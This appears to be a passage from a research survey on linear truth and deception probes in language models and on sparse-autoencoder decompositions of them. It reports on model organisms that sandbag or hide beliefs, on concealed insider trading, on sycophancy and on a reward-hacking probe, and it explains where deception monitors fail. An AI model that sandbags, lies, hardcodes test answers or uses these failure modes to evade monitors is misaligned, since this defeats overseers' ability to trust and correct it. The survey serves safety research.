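where Σ is now the covariance of all the test activations, A is the probe under test and B is a probe trained on the test domain. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probe B classifies those data almost perfectly. But it does show why a low ordinary cosine between two probes is poor evidence that they read different things.

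### Five candidates for a truth probe

A probe that separates true from false statements might be reading any of the following:

- factual truth
- the model's belief
- what the speaker in the text would assert
- the answer that the model is about to give
- typical phrasing

The speaker matters because language models learn to predict text by many authors, some of them wrong or dishonest. Each pair of properties that a probe might respond to requires a different contrast to tell the two apart.

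| Candidates | Contrast that separates them |
| --- | --- |
| Factual truth and belief | Statements about which the model is mistaken |
| Factual truth and speaker's assertion | True and false statements by a character who is known to lie |
| Factual truth and coming answer | An instruction to write "false" for true statements and "true" for false ones |
| Factual truth and phrasing | Unlikely truths and likely falsehoods |
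| Belief and speaker's assertion | A character who holds a view that the model rejects |
| Belief and coming answer | Lies by the model itself |
| Belief and phrasing | One claim in familiar and in unusual words |
| Speaker's assertion and coming answer | A question about a liar's statement, which the model answers honestly |
| Speaker's assertion and phrasing | The same sentence from an honest speaker and from a liar |
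| Coming answer and phrasing | Differently worded questions that lead to the same answer |

Most of these contrasts don't separate the other properties a probe might be responding to. For example, when a known liar says something false, the sentence is both what that speaker would assert and fairly predictable text.

### Negated statements

Negation exposed the problem early. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell failed on negated versions of their statements. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained such failures with two directions. One separates true from false statements whatever their grammar. The other separates them in affirmative sentences but reverses its sign when the sentence contains "not". Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise, the activation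 is then

h = m + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the one that depends on polarity. A difference in means trained on affirmative sentences gives w = 2(t_G + t_P). In negated sentences, true and false statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between their average scores is

w·2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe works on negated sentences if t_G is longer than t_P, and it ranks them backwards if t_P is longer.

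Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, both explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10 and worked well on them in the middle layers.

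The early probes seem to read whether a statement's city and country belong together, before the model has taken any "not" into account. This match corresponds to the product τp, which is 1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Paris and Australia. On the affirmative data alone, it can't be distinguished from truth, and the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture polarity. That isn't quite right, because polarity is the same for every statement in the affirmative training data and couldn't have separated the true ones from the false ones.

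The layer at which truth becomes decodable also depends on the task. It is early for single facts, but much later for arithmetic and for statements about how many of five listed cities are in a country. A truth probe trained on one layer and one kind of statement may therefore miss truths that the model computes only in later layers.

### What the user expects to hear

Ying and colleagues tested truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B on a wider range of material. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, so they are unlikely to be reading something specific to one subject.

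The probes failed on a dataset in which factual truth conflicts with what the user expects. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. A probe that responded only to factual truth would rank nearly every pair of true and false statements backwards and have an AUROC close to 0, while one that responded to whether the speaker says what the prompt calls for would score close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55. They may respond to a mixture of the two, or the instruction may change how the model represents the statements. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if it partly responded to factual truth with the sign reversed.

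The truth probes also scored about 0.55 on sycophancy. The model answered science and maths questions without any context, then answered each one again when it came from a user who claimed relevant expertise and said which answer they believed. If the model switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues labelled the switch a lie. But a model may reasonably change its mind when a self-described mathematician disagrees with it, and then it isn't lying. The low score could mean that the probes miss sycophantic lies, or that many of the examples are not lies.

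### Whether activations reveal more than the answer

A probe that reads the model's belief should be useful when the model's answer is wrong or dishonest, while one that reads the answer the model is about to give adds little to the answer itself. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model encoded the correct answer but generated a wrong one. Later studies have measured how much information the activations add beyond the output, and have mostly found small amounts.

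*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) first predicts errors from output-side information as a baseline, then adds the activations. Adding them raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task that depended on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. The probe alone did better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but so did the baseline. For Qwen, knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.983. A probe can therefore score highly while adding almost no information to the baseline.

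Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a gain of about three percentage points or less in predicting correct answers. It suggests the gain is small because a model must represent its decision to refuse or make something up, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world as well as the answer.

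Probes that seem to detect hidden knowledge can also be responding to the visible text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes on activations in the usual setting, where the model writes an answer. The paper then used a task in which the text offers no such clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model sees a proposed final position. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. For paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. So activations can contain information missing from the model's output, at least when the model has partly worked out the answer.

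Conversations provide another way to separate a stable belief from the current answer, because a model may change or keep its answer when the other speaker objects. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the score of a fixed truth probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept. This result does not show whether the probe reads belief or the coming answer, because a probe for either would behave this way if the model sincerely changed its mind.

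### A deception probe trained on instructions

Deception probes have a different target from truth probes, because a model can say something false by mistake and can deceive with a true statement. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained the best-known deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They inserted simple factual statements as the model's reply. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" instead of "honest". The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe can't rely on whether a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the…" turns out to be true.

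The test data were much more realistic. They included one set of role-play, one of sandbagging and two about insider trading, in which the model conceals the reason for a trade in a report or when asked to confirm it. AUROCs across the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

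The probe transfers from one-line facts to insider trading, so it can't be reading only the format of its training data. But its training examples are labeled by instruction, so it might respond to the intention to deceive, to a persona that the instruction evokes, or to the subject of deception. In its own summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research concludes that the probe may partly detect text related to deception. The probe fired much less on chat unrelated to deception than on the honest responses in the tests, and it sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception.

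A detector that responded only to topic would do well on the test with ordinary chat, because ordinary chat is rarely about deception. But it would do badly at separating honest from deceptive responses to similar scenarios, and the probe did this very well. So topic is probably only part of what the probe responds to. The rest could still be visible in the text, since GPT-4o saw only the transcripts and detected deception about as well as the best probes.

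One of the team's other probes, trained on role-play, separated honest from deceptive responses but not deceptive responses from ordinary chat. Another read the activations after the researchers had appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly. These differences suggest that the probes don't all find the same deception feature.

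### Matching the instructions to the deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe's performance depends on its training instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the factual statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

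The small effect of the facts shows that the probe hardly depends on the subject of the sentence. Natarajan and colleagues also take this as evidence that the instructions capture deceptive intent and not particular content, but a probe that responded to the persona or the wording of the instruction would also depend strongly on the instruction. The shares of variance also depend on how widely the researchers vary each factor, and simple facts about different subjects probably differ less in the relevant ways than instructions to bluff, exaggerate or conceal.

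They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and partial truths, along with pairs for non-deceptive behaviour and pairs that varied only the wording. On ten test sets, the probe trained on the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set gave 0.797.

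The gains varied widely. On lies about known facts in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised it to 0.697. On sandbagging, instructions about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. Where the model had been told to lie convincingly, the original probe already scored 0.984, and the best alternative added only 0.001.

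The figure of 0.797 overestimates what a monitor would achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner by its score on the test set. The best of about twenty probes will look better than the original partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.374 to 0.697, though, and matched probes also often did better in experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance. But probes trained on each test set's own kind of data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets. Even well-matched instructions therefore miss most of what separates honest from deceptive responses in these datasets, though some of what they miss will be format.

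### Changing the style and choosing the subspace

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined why deception probes fail, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It compared four accounts of how a model might encode deception:

- a single direction
- a subspace of several dimensions
- a cone, in which any positive mixture of certain directions counts as deception
- a proxy for uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the model's predictions

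On clean data, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Uncertainty does not explain the probes' success, since its correlation with their scores was at most 0.454 and removing its effect changed the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

The paper rejects the single direction because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. This is evidence against one dominant direction carrying the signal. A single direction can still separate the clean data, since every linear probe is a single direction and these probes were nearly perfect. The paper also found no statistically significant subspace, although probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. It concludes that deception is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the significance test.

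Its most useful result is that probes trained on examples in several styles reached a mean AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles they had not seen. The collapse was therefore caused by narrow training data rather than a limit of linear probes. Although this shows that a probe can learn to ignore style, it does not show that a probe trained on one kind of deception will work on another.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied probe transfer between kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the insider-trading and sandbagging sets. They represented the activations using the first 100 principal components of the role-play data and looked for subsets of those components on which a role-play probe would transfer.

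| Method | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play probe on full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe on 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe on components chosen with labelled test-domain data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components with labelled data left only about 15 for the report and 14 for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the search could succeed, even on held-out examples, without any shared deception feature. The role-play data fix the sign of each component's weight, and by chance many of the 100 signs will also suit the new domain. The search could be keeping those components. Repeating it with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from chance matches.

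The 19 components are better evidence because their selection used no data from the test domains. For each component, a language model described how the highest- and lowest-scoring role-play examples differed and rated how well that difference would generalise. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode details of the role-play scenarios, while those that transferred had more abstract descriptions. Of the five components that the search selected for more than one test set, three had the top rating, compared with one of the five that the original probe weighted most heavily. These counts are small, and the descriptions rest on a few examples per component. But the rise from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading report suggests that the original training data contained a more general signal that logistic regression did not pick out. The same method gained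 much less on sandbagging.

### Models whose beliefs researchers have checked

All these tests depend on correct labels. Researchers in this field usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes. Many tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to show an unwanted behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, but the test labels its reply a lie. The test therefore counts a miss if the probe correctly doesn't flag the reply, and a success if the probe flags it, even though the probe must then be responding to something other than a lie.

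Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Labels in prompted tests can be wrong too. In one dataset, models answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly under pressure, and their answers are labelled as lies on the assumption that the reference answers are correct. A model that checked the reference answers disagreed with 34% of them in examples labelled as lies and 13% in examples labelled as honest.

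In June 2026, the team published a test on 13 new model organisms built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some, for example, deliberately do badly at maths questions in English, and others assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The models reason in writing before they reply, and the researchers kept only examples in which this reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks. In French, a speaker's gender can change the form of a verb, so a translation can reveal what the model assumes. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

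Cooney and colleagues compared a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's method with one of their own. For their probe, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer.

| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
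| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The AUROC of 0.75 means both probes still carried some information about lying. Much of the fall to 0.52 came from the cut-off, which no longer lay between honest and dishonest responses.

In a further test, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt, without any training. Goldowsky-Dill's method did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems to miss this kind of lie, a denial of knowledge, whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably did cause that probe's drop.

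A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. The design favoured it, because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test is circular, since proving that a model is lying requires a method that can detect the lie. The test therefore leaves out lies that no method can detect.

### Many kinds of deception or one shared feature

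Deception probes may fail because deception is a loose family of behaviours with no feature in common. Alternatively, models may have a general deception feature that the probes miss because the probes' training data are too narrow.

Several results seem to favour a shared feature but are compatible with both readings. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, including sycophancy and the inverted statements, it did well on every one. They infer that general directions exist. But suppose that lies of type i shift the activations by g + eᵢ, where g is common to all types and each eᵢ is specific to one and perpendicular to the rest. The average shift over k types is

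w = g + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)/k

Even if g is zero, w·eᵢ = |eᵢ|²/k is positive for every type in the training data. So if the noise is low enough, the joint probe can succeed on all of them by adding up unrelated features.

The two readings lead to different predictions for a type that was not in the training data. The probe stays at chance if g is zero, however many types it was trained on, but transfer improves with k if g is not zero, because the specific parts shrink relative to g. For the truth of statements, the evidence favours a shared feature. Probes transferred directly between Ying and colleagues' five types, and Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. The feature may still have limits, since Orgad and colleagues found that probes for the truthfulness of a model's own answers transferred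 only between tasks that need similar skills.

More varied training data has helped less with deception. Cooney and colleagues trained a version of Goldowsky-Dill's probe on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The change varied by model, with Qwen 3.6 27B rising from 0.84 to 0.92 and Qwen 3.5 27B falling from 0.95 to 0.82. This is evidence against an easily found feature shared by different kinds of deception, but it isn't strong, because all the training examples were still short facts after an instruction. Nobody has yet trained a probe on many kinds of verified, unprompted deception and tested it on a new kind.

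At present, the evidence fits many kinds of deception better than a single kind, though the subspace results suggest that some kinds share more than ordinary probes detect. Lying is also too narrow a target for probes. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, and that truth probes detect this much less well than lies. In both cases, the speaker wants the listener to believe something false. Berger therefore suggests looking for the model's representation of what its listener believes. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on isolated true and false sentences to find that representation.

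## Breaking a probe's direction into features

Tests on new datasets show how a probe's score changes with the input. Researchers can also calculate how much each feature in an activation contributes to the score. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so if the activation is a sum of interpretable features, the score is the sum of their contributions. Most studies that calculate these contributions take their features from a sparse autoencoder.

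### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic (2023) argued against breaking a network down into its neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

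A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them again. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, slightly adapted, it computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

The encoder W_enc reads the activation h and decides how strongly each feature fires. The function σ sets most of the strengths fᵢ to zero on any given input. Each feature that does fire adds its direction dᵢ, scaled by fᵢ, to the reconstruction ĥ. Training typically minimises

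‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term of the SAE's training loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once. Some SAEs replace the second term by keeping only the k strongest features. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

### Splitting a probe's score

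The reconstruction is never perfect. Let e = h − ĥ be the error. Substituting ĥ + e for h in the probe's score gives

w·h + b = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + constant

where the constant is w·b_dec + b. A feature's contribution is therefore its strength fᵢ multiplied by its alignment with the probe, w·dᵢ. The equation is exact as long as it includes the error term.

Suppose we use a dictionary of three features to break down the direction of a truth probe for statements about cities. Feature A responds to legal citations, B to familiar facts and C to place names.

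| Part of the score | Alignment w·d | Strength on a true statement | Contribution | Strength on a false statement | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Feature C | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Error term | | | 0.1 | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | −0.3 |

Feature A is the best aligned, but it never fires on these statements and contributes nothing. Feature C contributes to every score, but by the same amount for true and false statements, so it doesn't help to separate them. Of the gap of 1.8 between the two scores, B accounts for 1.6 and the error term for 0.2. To explain why a probe separates two classes, one should therefore rank features by the difference in their average contributions,

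(average fᵢ on true statements − average fᵢ on false statements) × (w·dᵢ)

and not by alignment. High alignment with an inactive feature like A is easy to get. An SAE has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and some will lie near w only because they resemble a direction that matters.

### Comparing a truth probe with the model's output

Tiwari and colleagues applied this decomposition to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction as the probe. They instructed the model to give deceptive True/False answers about factual statements on six subjects, each in affirmative and negated form. Under this instruction, the probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

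They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment, |w·dᵢ|, and also by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. For the sensitivity ranking, they used the margin

M = logit(True) − logit(False)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. They averaged |∂M/∂fᵢ|, the size of the margin's slope with respect to each feature's strength, over the statements. The two rankings had 2 features in common in their top 16, 12 in their top 100 and 22 in their top 200. An overlap of about 12% is far above chance, which would give 0.6 features in the top 100, but most of the features on each list are missing from the other.

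The team then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's fᵢdᵢ from the layer-20 activation, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The shared set contained features that ranked high on both lists. For the activation-aware set, they gave every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. This method accounts for how strongly each feature fires. Only 3 of the 16 features it selected were among the 16 best aligned.

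| Removed from the activation | Answers that flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 | not reported |
| Activation-aware set | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared set | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Best-aligned features | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Features with the largest slopes | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from broken output. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either, since removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, while removing the shared set took away only 5.7%.

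The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is stronger than this table supports. The activation-aware set is the best approximation to what the probe reads, because the team chose it only for reproducing the probe's score. Removing it flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, so the features that make up this probe's score evidently affect the model's answer. The best-aligned features affect it much less, probably because many of them resemble feature A and hardly fire. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activation. The activation-aware set also produced both the largest shift in the probe's score and the most flips of any set of features, which doesn't fit their statement that shifts in the score run opposite to shifts in behaviour.

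The 12% overlap has the same weakness, because neither ranking includes fᵢ. The overlap might be much larger if features were ranked by fᵢ(w·dᵢ), their contribution to the probe's score, and by fᵢ(∂M/∂fᵢ), their approximate contribution to the answer.

The shared set also has an advantage over the best-aligned features partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features by the slope of the same margin that they later used to count flips. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that only the probe ranked highly. This rules out overfitting to particular statements, but it doesn't remove the advantage of selecting only the shared set for its effect on the output.

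The paper's headline figure of up to 27% comes from removing 54 shared features, not 16. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the margin in the opposite direction. With 16 removed, the rate also varied between sets of statements, from 24% for affirmative Spanish translations to zero for affirmative statements about animals and negated statements about inventors. These results all come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

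### Why removing truth features did not make the model honest

Removing the 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy on 800 statements from 40.3% to 33.0%, although the prompt told the model to deceive and disrupting the features behind its answers might have made it honest. The removal changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Given the drop in accuracy, about 74 of these 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

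The shared features carry part of the truth direction, and their contributions raise the margin M. Subtracting them lowers M and pushes the answer towards False, whether or not the statement is true. This made the model honest when it had lied by calling a false statement True, but it produced the lie the prompt had asked for when the model had disobeyed and called a true statement True. To restore honesty in general, an intervention would have to raise M for true statements and lower it for false ones.

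Tiwari and colleagues treat the consistent direction of the flips as the sign that these features are causal. But the model had answered True on 710 of the 800 statements, so 89% of flips would have gone from True to False if every answer had been equally likely to flip. The observed share was 96%. The comparison with random features, which flipped under 1% of answers, is much better evidence that the features affect the model's answers.

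### Whether a probe has a definite list of features

Tiwari and colleagues did not use a logistic-regression probe for their main analysis, although it was just as accurate. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every regularisation strength they tried, but the features best aligned with it changed. They compared the top 30 features of the unregularised probe with those of three regularised probes using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

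| Regularisation | Jaccard index | Features in common, out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong | 0.07 | 4 |

They conclude that "the features the probe relies on" is not well defined without an arbitrary choice of regularisation. This is true of logistic regression as a method, but a single trained probe has one weight vector, which has a definite decomposition in a given SAE. Generalising from that decomposition to "what truth probes read" is a problem because an equally accurate probe may have a very different list of features.

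The instability is less surprising because a stronger penalty moves a probe's direction from the filter towards the pattern. Features that serve only to cancel noise would then drop off the list. Ranking by contribution might give more stable lists, since it would exclude features that never fire. Some instability would remain, because two features that always fire together can exchange weight without changing any score.

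The general truth direction has no setting to choose, so using it makes the list of features reproducible, but this doesn't make the list correct. A sensible claim about what a probe reads would name the training data, the penalty and the SAE, and would cover only the features that stay on the list when these change.

### What features revealed about datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on the feature strengths fᵢ instead of decomposing existing probes. They tested these SAE probes on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. Each probe could use the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. When they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, an SAE probe beat the ordinary methods on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered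 average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

They were more useful for finding faults in the data. For example, a single feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, and it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The team found that ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space. Since the probes read the last token, this confound was enough for a good score.

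Another task used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, and most of these did look ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. Where the vote differed from the label, the single feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Logistic regression had presumably learned some of the labelling errors, which a single feature has little capacity to fit.

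Features can also show why a probe fails on new data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. The feature represents the English phrase rather than the kind of room, since it fired more strongly on the English phrase than on its translations into 15 other languages and did not fire at all on the French one.

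Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have discovered the faults in both datasets without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic-regression probe for detecting ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest. The equivalent probe for CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. Looking at which ordinary text a probe scores highest takes little compute, needs no dictionary and tests the actual probe, so it is a sensible first step. But an SAE can separate several influences on a score, while the top-scoring text may reveal only the largest one.

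### What the dictionary leaves out

A decomposition explains only the part of the score that the SAE reconstructs. For the truth probe in Gemma, the squared reconstruction error averaged 21% of the squared size of the activation, so the error vector was nearly half as long as the activation. We can't work out from this alone how much of the probe's score is missing, because the probe uses one direction out of thousands, and the error could lie mostly along that direction or at right angles to it.

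Tiwari and colleagues found a case where the SAE's error lay mostly along the probe's direction. The probe, which was already published, detects reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, in the form of code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the error term. Removing 50 features selected for this probe flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on real activations. Testing only on the reconstruction would therefore have greatly overstated how much the probe depends on those features.

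Anyone can run this check by comparing w·ĥ with w·h before interpreting any feature. Reconstruction error also worsens the model's predictions. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction at one layer made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. SAEs have improved since then, but the estimate shows how much a dictionary can omit while its features still look sensible.

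### Features that track words

The omissions may not be random. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty favours simple cues over complex properties. They model the activation on a piece of written reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that nearly always accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions. The vector g stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. Suppose the dictionary is perfect and contains exactly these k perpendicular directions. Minimising the SAE's loss then shrinks each coordinate of h by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

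Suppose a and b are both 1, g covers 100 directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The rest has the same total size, but each of its 100 coordinates is typically about 0.1, so nearly all of them are below 0.3 and become zero. Ma and colleagues' bound implies that, on average, at most about 0.3% of the squared length of b·g remains.

A linear probe has no such threshold, so it can add up a hundred small coordinates. If a probe reads a property spread over many directions, an SAE could still attribute the probe's score to features for a few accompanying words and leave the rest in the error term. The idealised model ignores how SAEs learn their directions, but it gives a reason to distrust a decomposition that contains only word features, especially when the error term is large.

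To test whether this happens, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from general web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. This range includes small effects, and the team classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens, which inflates the count. In their three main models, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect.

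Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that did not respond. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detected, then to write text without reasoning that would activate it and to paraphrase real reasoning so that it would not. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a handful of counterexamples, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also have failed. The result is good evidence against calling any of these a "reasoning feature", but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of reasoning, which Ma and colleagues say could be spread over many features.

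### What a feature's name and score leave open

A feature may not do what its description suggests, even if the description is accurate. Liu and Deng note that the texts on which a feature fires show what the encoder reads, whereas the feature's effect on the model depends on the direction the decoder writes. The probe formula involves both, because the encoder determines fᵢ and the decoder determines w·dᵢ. In a May 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe several features that fire on the word "green" and promote similar words, yet affect the model's behaviour differently.

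The statistics that researchers use to pick out features have the same limitation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested them in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* One prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first hardly changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, but their theory explains why it can arise.

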